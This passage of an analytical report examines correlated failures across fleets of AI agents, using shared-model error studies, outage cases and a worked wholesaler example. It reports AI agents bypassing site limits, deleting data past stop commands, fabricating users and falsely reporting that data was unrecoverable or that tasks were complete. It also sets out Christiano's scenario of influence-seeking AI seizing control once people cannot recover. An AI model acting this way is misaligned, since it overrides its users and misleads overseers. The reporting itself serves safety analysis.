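US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. The case matters for joint failure because agents on the same model may well find the same way round the same obstacle. The remedy was also blunt, because it removed access from every evaluation, whether or not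 anything had gone wrong there. A laboratory can do that to its own tests fairly easily, but a company that depends on the same agents to buy stock and answer customers would find it much harder.

Irreversible actions do more harm because no amount of recovery capacity can undo them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, making a trade or deleting a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public API are irreversible. Even at that rate, 1,000 agents that each took 100 actions a day would take about 800 irreversible actions a day.

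Reversibility also depends on how many actions need reversing at once. Suppose the tape supplier accepts cancellations until 5 p.m., and the wholesaler has three clerks who can each cancel 60 orders in an afternoon. They could easily cancel any one of the 240 oversized orders, or any hundred, but they can cancel only 180 before the deadline, so the other 60 ship.

Persistence means that an agent keeps running, or keeps its memory, after its original task ends. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran around the clock and could edit their long-term memories and their own operating instructions. A mistake in either can affect every later task, and restarting the agent doesn't help if it reloads the file containing the mistake.

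When faults last a long time, many agents can be faulty at once even without a common cause. If each working agent has a 1% chance of going wrong each day and someone repairs it within a day, about 10 of the wholesaler's 1,000 agents are faulty at any time. If repairs take ten days, about 90 are.

Letting agents instruct other agents increases the number that can fail together. If each of the 200 software agents may start ten helpers, a fault in their shared model can affect 2,200 agents instead of 200. The helpers also inherit any misunderstanding from the agent that started them. An emergency stop has to reach the helpers too, including any missing from the company's list of agents.

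Greater authority often removes the person who could take over. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case of a researcher at Meta who let an agent sort her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval before acting, but its memory system dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand.

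One person could take over the work of one failed agent. But Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems. If the wholesaler keeps 20 employees who can each do the work of five agents, it can replace 100 agents. That is more than enough for ten independent failures a day, but if all 300 purchasing agents fail, 200 have no replacement. After several quiet months, those 20 employees will look like an unnecessary expense. If the company dismisses them, its capacity to recover will fall, but the agents' daily records won't show the change.

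### Authority passed down a chain

When one agent instructs another, the second may take the request itself as a sign that somebody approved it. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for current AI agents, this zone includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. A slight misreading of the principal's intent can therefore pass down a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

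Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to make sure the company doesn't run out of packing tape before the holidays. The planning agent decides to buy $200,000 worth and divides the job among 40 purchasing agents, each of which places a $5,000 order. Each order is within the amount a purchasing agent can spend without permission, so none of them asks. A payment agent receives 40 requests from agents it recognizes and makes the payments. The manager never approved the total, and no agent was responsible for checking it against the manager's goal.

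A longer chain of agents adds few real checks if the agents share a blind spot, and even fewer if each assumes an earlier agent has already checked.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where a junior officer may hesitate to correct a captain. They suggest that an agent's tendency to please and follow instructions could similarly discourage it from challenging a request. They argue by analogy here and don't measure how often this happens.

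Shapira and colleagues offer some direct evidence. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, some fell for impersonation, and unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. In other cases the agents refused, for example when someone asked for help forging an email. The study doesn't measure how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and one success was enough to show that a weakness existed. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software was faulty, so the study shows what broad permissions make possible more than what agents do on their own.

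A person can approve every step and still get a result they didn't want. Huang argues that people authorise tasks and software checks individual operations, but harm appears in outcomes. His main example is an entrepreneur who used a coding agent from the company Replit and wrote his key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake users. Huang treats this as a series of steps that were each plausible but together produced something nobody had authorised. That description fits the tape purchase better than the Replit case, where the deletion would have been alarming on its own.

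The Replit agent also told the entrepreneur that he couldn't recover the data, when he could. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted them. Such reports make recovery harder, because people can't repair damage they don't know about and may give up on damage they could repair. In a joint failure, false reports could also hide how many agents have failed.

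### How much autonomy users grant

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it measures. In its February study, new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

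The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, and watching may work well for one agent on one screen, but a person with 50 agents can't watch them all.

Anthropic found that 73% of agents' actions in other companies' products built on its models appeared to have some human involvement. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people are least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot. Claude made these judgements from single actions, without seeing the surrounding system. It may have missed some human review, and some of the riskiest actions may be simulations.

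By August the company had concluded that step-by-step approval wasn't working. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment, where researchers replaced one permission request per tester with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but the gap between them and the automated check is very large.

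Anthropic then made the automated check the default for most subscribers, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The check looks safer on average than what it replaced, but the same check now screens commands for a great many agents, so a harmful command that it regularly misjudges could pass in every session where it comes up. Blocking safe commands could also cause trouble, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If the check suddenly began to block ordinary work across the wholesaler's 200 software agents, all 200 could ask for human decisions at about the same time.

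### When a society cannot recover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano made the argument about recovery capacity for society as a whole. As automated systems take over more of the work of companies, police forces and armies, he wrote, people eventually reach a point where they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock would cause errors in a few automated systems, and those errors would put other systems in situations unlike any in their training. Those systems would then fail too, and frightened people would make matters worse.

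Christiano combined this with a more contentious claim. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence for its own sake would perform well to get it. Training might therefore produce such systems without anyone noticing. They would behave as intended for as long as people could recover from a failure and remove them. Once people could no longer do so, the systems would care more about how much they controlled after a catastrophe than about cooperating with existing institutions. In the wholesaler's case, the chance of a joint failure is 1% however much authority the agents have, but on Christiano's argument the chance itself jumps once their combined authority is large enough.

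Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Christiano's essay that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them with world leaders. The world might well be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders would need a way to coordinate and commit to the plan.

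Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for such systems to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might expect people to take back their influence eventually, or hope to seize resources in the confusion. People might even hand them more power to deal with the crisis. He thought they wouldn't need much coordination either. In China's warlord era, many military commanders broke away in the same period without a binding agreement. Dai thinks today's leaders hold back because most of them see nothing to gain from a coup.

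Ngo thought the outcome depended on whether enough AI systems could cause and profit from a catastrophe despite opposition from others. He expected this to be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He later reread the essay, found it too vague, and became less confident in the scenario. For instance, he hadn't explained whether AI systems would have to control the military or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable.

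Ngo's first objection applies to systems that weigh gains and losses, but not to a purchasing agent that misreads a price list, because that agent isn't pursuing influence and won't be more careful when more is at stake. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the accidental half of Christiano's argument. The complaint about vagueness applies to both halves. The wholesaler can compare a $100 million loss with a $5 million reserve, but Christiano offers no comparable measure for a society, and without one it is hard to tell how near the point of no recovery is. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also warned that if people became good at stopping small failures early, they might never get a medium-sized one as a warning, which is the difficulty with clean records on a much larger scale.

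### Better agents, smaller permissions and the human alternative

If agents become more reliable and their authority stays the same, expected losses fall, but in practice people give better agents more authority. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the failure rate falls tenfold and authority rises a hundredfold, the expected loss becomes ten times as large. The rate of fleet-wide shocks also might not fall as fast as the rate of ordinary errors.

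Dividing authority among more agents limits the damage from a single failure, but does not by itself limit the damage from a joint one. Suppose the wholesaler takes the authority of ten agents with $100,000 each and spreads it over 1,000 agents with $1,000 each. A single failure now costs a hundredth as much, but if every agent fails, the cost is still $1 million. The figure to compare with the reserve is the combined authority of all the agents that one cause could affect, and permission limits protect against joint failure only if they reduce that total. Division can also hide a danger, because permissions that are safe for each agent alone can combine to produce a harmful outcome, as Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show with a model worked out by hand in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*.

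Refusing to delegate also means giving up benefits. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have adopted it first. Suppose that giving each agent $100,000 of authority earns the wholesaler an extra $1.5 million a day, against an expected daily loss of $1 million. The wholesaler would gain $500,000 a day on average, but if a joint failure would bankrupt it and has a 1% chance of happening each day, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 days. Bankruptcy would also end its future earnings. Suppliers and customers would bear much of the loss beyond the reserve, so the company's own calculation is likely to understate the danger. The company could still allow each agent $5,000 a day without any risk of exceeding the reserve, and could safely allow more to groups of agents that share no common cause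 of failure.

People also fail together, so agents should be compared with the staff they replace. Three hundred human buyers might all misread the same confusing price list. They would probably place their orders over hours or days, giving somebody time to notice the excess stock, but that advantage comes from their slowness, not better judgement. The effect of long sessions on Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers share weaknesses too.

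Human reviewers don't necessarily catch what software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous too, so adding a human reviewer after the check would provide less protection than the reviewer's overall record suggests.

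## Shared models, tools and suppliers as common causes

To work out how many agents one fault could reach, a company has to know what its agents share. The wholesaler's 1,000 agents all run on one model, so they share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Agents on other models have different weights, but those models may have been trained on much the same data and with much the same methods. A company may also give all its agents the same system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before every task) or the same software update. Nearly all agents also depend on outside services such as email, cloud computing and the identity systems that check who is logging in and what they may open.

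| What the agents share | What can trigger a joint failure | Which agents it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical weights | An input that the model handles badly | Agents on that model, at any company, that meet the input |
| Similar training data and methods | A question that different models get wrong for similar reasons | Agents on many models, including competitors' models |
| One system prompt or update | Bad wording or code, either at once or when conditions later change | Every agent that receives it or relies on the updated software |
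| Tools, cloud services or identity systems | An outage, a wrong result or a wrong permission | Every agent that depends on the service, whatever its model |

A fault in a model usually makes agents do the wrong thing while they seem to be working normally, whereas a fault in a service more often stops them, which people notice sooner. An identity system can fail in either way, by locking out every agent or by giving all 300 purchasing agents access to the payroll.

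### Copies of one model

In several cases in Anthropic's August study, agents made the same choices as each other. Of 30 agents that built a game, 18 chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, all the agents settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which cut their rewards.

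In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Asking more often helps one agent if the others ask rarely, but fails when they all do it. By contrast, an order based on a misread price list would be wrong even if only one agent placed it.

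We can't tell from these examples how often agents running on the same model make the same choice. Anthropic expects people's choices to vary more than agents' do, but it didn't test people on the same tasks.

Different contexts make copies less alike, but only if the differences bear on the decision. Suppose that on 1% of days a supplier sends a price list that the model misreads, and that a purchasing agent avoids the mistake only if its records include an old delivery slip showing cartons of ten. Different customer names or a different tone of instruction won't help. If the confusing list arrives with probability q, and each agent independently lacks the slip with probability s, the correlation between two agents' failures is

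r = s(1 − q)/(1 − qs)

which is close to s when q is small. If no agent has a slip, r is 1. If half of them have one, r is about 0.5, and on a bad day about 150 of the 300 purchasing agents fail. Even if nine agents in ten have one, r is about 0.1, and the 300 agents give about as much protection as 10 independent ones. In practice the contexts wouldn't be independent either, because agents in one company read many of the same files.

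Copies of a model can also differ by chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents answer 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents on different models. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even ten agents with the lower correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.2.

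### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

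On HELM, two models agreed 2.2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were 6.6 points for a shared company and 5.0 for higher accuracy, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. A company that picks the two most accurate models from competing suppliers may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

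Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A shared origin is one possible explanation.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants would deserve to be turned down everywhere, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can be rejected by every firm, even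 though the firms have no contact with each other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond chance. It calculates observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement and 1 when the models agree completely.

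Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give their chosen answer a probability of 1. By chance alone, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

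Both studies assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of why errors are more correlated among more accurate models. If the key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer, and these cases make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes when they make fewer real ones.

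Newer studies find the same pattern, but their results also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.95.

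Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that this would happen on 2.3% of problems, so the pairwise correlations understated how often the whole group failed. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a marking error would look the same as all 67 models failing together.

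Using models from different families seems to help only a little. In Chen's tests on a smaller group of 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to test whether pairs of models accept the same false claims. Pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

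How often two models make the same error depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 8.2%. If the new model accepted 26% of false claims at that same correlation, the figure would return to 9.8%.

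### Hidden flaws or hard questions

Two models can fail together because they share a flaw or because some questions are hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary programs. Zinner (2026) tried to separate these causes in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement between models, was 0.498. After adjusting for question difficulty, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018. Zinner concluded that most of the agreement was consistent with shared difficulty, and that high raw agreement alone isn't enough to show a hidden monoculture.

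The adjustment uses a two-parameter item-response model, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty and a score for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It uses these and a model's overall ability to predict the chance that the model answers correctly. The residual is the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus that prediction. When two models fail the same question, their residuals are large and add a lot to the correlation if models of their ability usually get it right, but are small and add little if the question is rated very hard.

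CAPA and the correlation of residuals are different statistics, so the drop from 0.498 to −0.018 isn't a fall along one scale.

Suppose the wholesaler has two models read price lists. Nine lists in ten are easy, and each model misreads 1% of them. Each misreads 60% of the hard ones. The models share no flaw, and their errors are independent on lists of the same difficulty. Even so, both fail on 3.6% of all lists, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.49 before adjusting for difficulty and zero after. For the company, the hard lists are still the common cause, because the second model fails to catch more than half of the first one's errors and the company pays for the wrong orders.

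The adjustment matters for choosing a remedy. Switching models could fix the problem if one model has a flaw that others lack, but if the list is hard for every model, the company would do better to ask the supplier for a clearer one.

A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a shared flaw, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the AI models' own answers. If all the models had learned the same false fact, the method would rate every question about that fact as hard. The statistical model is also usually fitted so that the predicted number of right answers to each question matches the actual number, which makes the residuals on each question sum to zero. This almost guarantees an average correlation close to zero, even if some pairs of AI models are closely related.

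In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) demonstrated the problem on the data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Adjusting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and turned some slightly negative. But when Jo and colleagues applied the same adjustment to OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models, because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until another model gets it right. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failure. They concluded that the HELM data can't settle whether there is monoculture, but that the more varied Hugging Face models do show some, in clusters that seem to follow the models' origins.

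An independent measure of difficulty would avoid this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed when labelling each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% expected from independent models with the same error rates. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They also shared a bias towards answering "contradiction". When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only about a sixth of the items.

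Kohli's result is good evidence that models have more in common than difficulty with the things people find hard. It contradicts Zinner less than it appears from the numbers, because some sentences may be easy for people but hard for nearly all language models, and Zinner would count those as difficult while Kohli wouldn't. Goel and colleagues say that difficulty is not a significant confounder, but they mean that it doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy, which leaves open how much of the similarity itself comes from difficulty.

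Other studies find some correlation left after an adjustment. Zinner tested ten models on 1,500 new questions and measured a small positive dependence between families, 0.068. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), ten models fell into two distinct groups. One group had a correlation of 0.90 across 62 questions, and 0.84 after subtracting each question's average. But an average over both groups describes neither well, so subtracting it would leave much of the agreement within each group in place.

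Zinner's main result has practical limits too. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. The public data contain summaries but not individual answers, so other researchers can't redo the analysis from the start. Zinner also found that models which failed on similar questions rarely grouped by developer. He warns that the number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of how many independent models there are, although the finding doesn't make the developer irrelevant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning.

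### One instruction or update for every agent

Different models can fail together if they receive the same bad instruction. Suppose a manager adds "keep at least 30 days of stock" to the system prompt shared by 300 purchasing agents, intending it only for the fastest-selling goods. All 300 could start buying slow-selling stock, even if half of them ran on another company's model. The fault takes effect as soon as the new prompt goes out, without an unusual price list to trigger it.

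Zinner tested shared instructions as well as shared questions. Models failed together about 4.3 times as often when their shared instructions contained a severe conflict. Two tests with milder errors in shared instructions showed no clear effect. The severe case shows that bad instructions can make different models fail together, but not how often companies' real instructions do so.

A defective update may also cause no failures at first. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing an update on the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software. The update contained a defect that, under heavy load, made parts of a Windows process interfere with each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the company's load tests missed the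 defect because they focused on weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, dates the Outlook outage to around noon on 12 November. About 15 hours earlier, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had switched to the gateway that also carries email. An unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. This "had no impact on its own", according to a Microsoft executive quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), but together with the extra traffic it triggered a defect in the servers. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same defect and also stopped. Within two hours, more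 than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Microsoft had spare servers, but they all ran the same faulty code, so each one that took over extra work became more likely to fail. Recovery was slower because the faulty change was months old, and the company's usual tools for undoing changes couldn't quickly reverse it.

### Shared services

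The outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. An agent that needed Outlook to read a customer's order would have been stuck whichever model it ran on. Splitting the wholesaler's fleet between two models would therefore not have helped that day if all its email was still with Microsoft.

Agents could also make such an outage last longer. As Microsoft's servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause its outage. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents responded to a failed connection by trying 30 times a second. If each of the wholesaler's 1,000 agents did the same, they would send 30,000 requests a second to a service that was restarting.

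Agents that run on the same model also share its supplier. If the supplier's servers go down, all of these agents stop, including any that the company set aside as backups.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was the first of several failures that week. On 13 November, a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for over four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage. Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 17 November.

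Outages that occur close together do not necessarily share a cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), found no evidence that seven outages in six days were linked. The government and the companies denied a link, and the explanations differed: an old defect at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan, and an internal update at Apple.

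Independent events can also cluster by chance. If major outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, about 63% of years would contain at least one calendar week with four or more. A week with seven would still be surprising, but reporters were looking for more outages once Microsoft and the airports had failed, and a sign-in problem at Marriott might have gone unnoticed in a quieter month. We would need to know how often outages of this size normally happen, counted by the same standard, to judge how unusual the cluster was.

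AI was indirectly connected to at least one of the outages. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some systems did "not come back up", and that this was what had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could be the same work.

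Hurried PHP patching cannot have caused Microsoft's defect, because the defect went out in July and the PHP alert came in October. The US government's warning about another AI-found flaw, in the language Java, cannot explain the earlier outages either, because it came out only on 17 November.

A security alert can still cause failures at many organisations at about the same time, because they all have to change important systems quickly, with less testing than usual, and some of those changes go wrong. This can happen even if the organisations don't share a faulty patch. People spread this work over days or weeks, but if the wholesaler and other companies let software agents install urgent patches without asking, much of it could happen within the same hour.

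## How agents mislead each other through what they all read

Agents that run on different models and use different suppliers can still fail together if they read the same pages. They often write to those pages too, so one agent can take another's mistake as evidence even if the two never exchange messages.

Suppose one of the wholesaler's purchasing agents checks a supplier's website, but the page only half loads and shows no packing tape. The agent writes "possible tape shortage" in the shared supplier file. A second agent reads the note, orders three months' stock instead of one, and gives the shortage as its reason in the order log. A third agent mistakes the note and the large order for two separate signs of a shortage, and orders six months' stock. A support agent then warns a customer that tape may arrive late, and records the warning in the customer's ticket. The supplier file, the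 order log and the ticket now all mention a shortage because of the same half-loaded page.

That evening the supplier really does run low, because the wholesaler acted on the claim and bought so much tape. Until then, copying the claim had only made it look better supported. An agent that checks the website again, as a careful agent should, now finds no tape and reports that the shortage is real.

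Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a shortage has a 10% chance of being real, and that an independent observer is four times as likely to report a shortage if it is real than if it is not. One report raises the chance to 31%, and five independent reports raise it to 99%. If four of the five reports only repeat the first, the chance is still 31%, but an agent that counts reports without tracing their sources will put it at 99%.

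Belief in the nonexistent mailing list seems to have spread through the AI Village partly in this way, because the empty file gave the agents another apparent sign that the list was real.

### How errors grow and travel

Agents often summarise or rewrite a source, which can introduce errors even if the original was right. Hammond and colleagues tested this on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from each new version. On average, the share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce that fall, and few readers would notice such a small loss in a single rewrite.

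GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which would probably lose less information. It rewrote the articles and also answered the questions, so some of the wrong answers may be reading mistakes. Leaving out details is also reasonable in a humorous version. The score doesn't separate missing facts from false ones, although a false pack size would harm the wholesaler more than a missing one, which an agent could look up.

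Each version in that experiment had one reader, but in a fleet some agents have many more readers than others. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents form their own networks over 100 steps. As the agents answered questions or debated, they decided how much attention to give each other's contributions. The researchers then froze the networks, ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions, and counted how many agents gave false or correct answers after each round. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached a larger share of the network, while false claims from agents at the edge often stayed there. True claims also spread better from central agents.

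An agent's instructions could affect its influence more than the strength of its model did. "Explainers", which provided answers, generally became more influential than "verifiers", which checked them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. Giving less weight to what explainers told verifiers generally improved the answers when the prominent agents were less reliable, but made them worse when the prominent agents were more reliable. For the wholesaler, this suggests putting its most accurate agent in charge of the supplier summary that everyone reads, rather than whichever agent writes the most.

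The study probably overstates how readily agents form such hierarchies by themselves, because its rules gave agents that were already prominent more chances to connect. It is also hard to judge how much an agent's position alone matters, because the text and the caption describe the same results differently. The text compares claims from central agents with claims from agents at the edge, while the caption compares networks with reliable prominent agents to networks with unreliable ones. The agents also exchanged direct messages, which differs from reading a shared file, but a file that 300 agents consult is in much the same position as a central agent.

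### An outdated page at Amazon

A shared page that was accurate when written can mislead agents if the facts have since changed. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, and reports soon linked them to AI. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried a Financial Times report, quoted an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

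Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated to each other, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

The internal documents suggest that this incident was separate from the worst of the outages. According to NDTV, which relayed a Business Insider report on them, the documents link Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to an incident on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times and about 120,000 orders were lost. They attribute an outage on 5 March, in which 6.3 million orders were lost, to a change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process. Some later accounts merged the two. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, goes from a six-hour failure that blocked checkout to the outdated wiki and then to the lost orders, as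 if they were all one event.

The six-hour failure was the one on 5 March, according to the date in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon attributed the failure at the time to "a software code deployment". This explanation fits the documents. Amazon's statement doesn't date the wiki incident, but if only one incident involved AI, it was most likely the smaller one on 2 March.

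Amazon also maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. That is a fair point about the engineer's permissions, but the bad advice also contributed. The case is only weak evidence about joint failure, since it involved one engineer and one tool, and Amazon doesn't report that the page misled anyone else. But an outdated page could easily mislead many agents at once, and if those agents could make the change themselves, no engineer would be there to question the advice.

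### Feedback through prices

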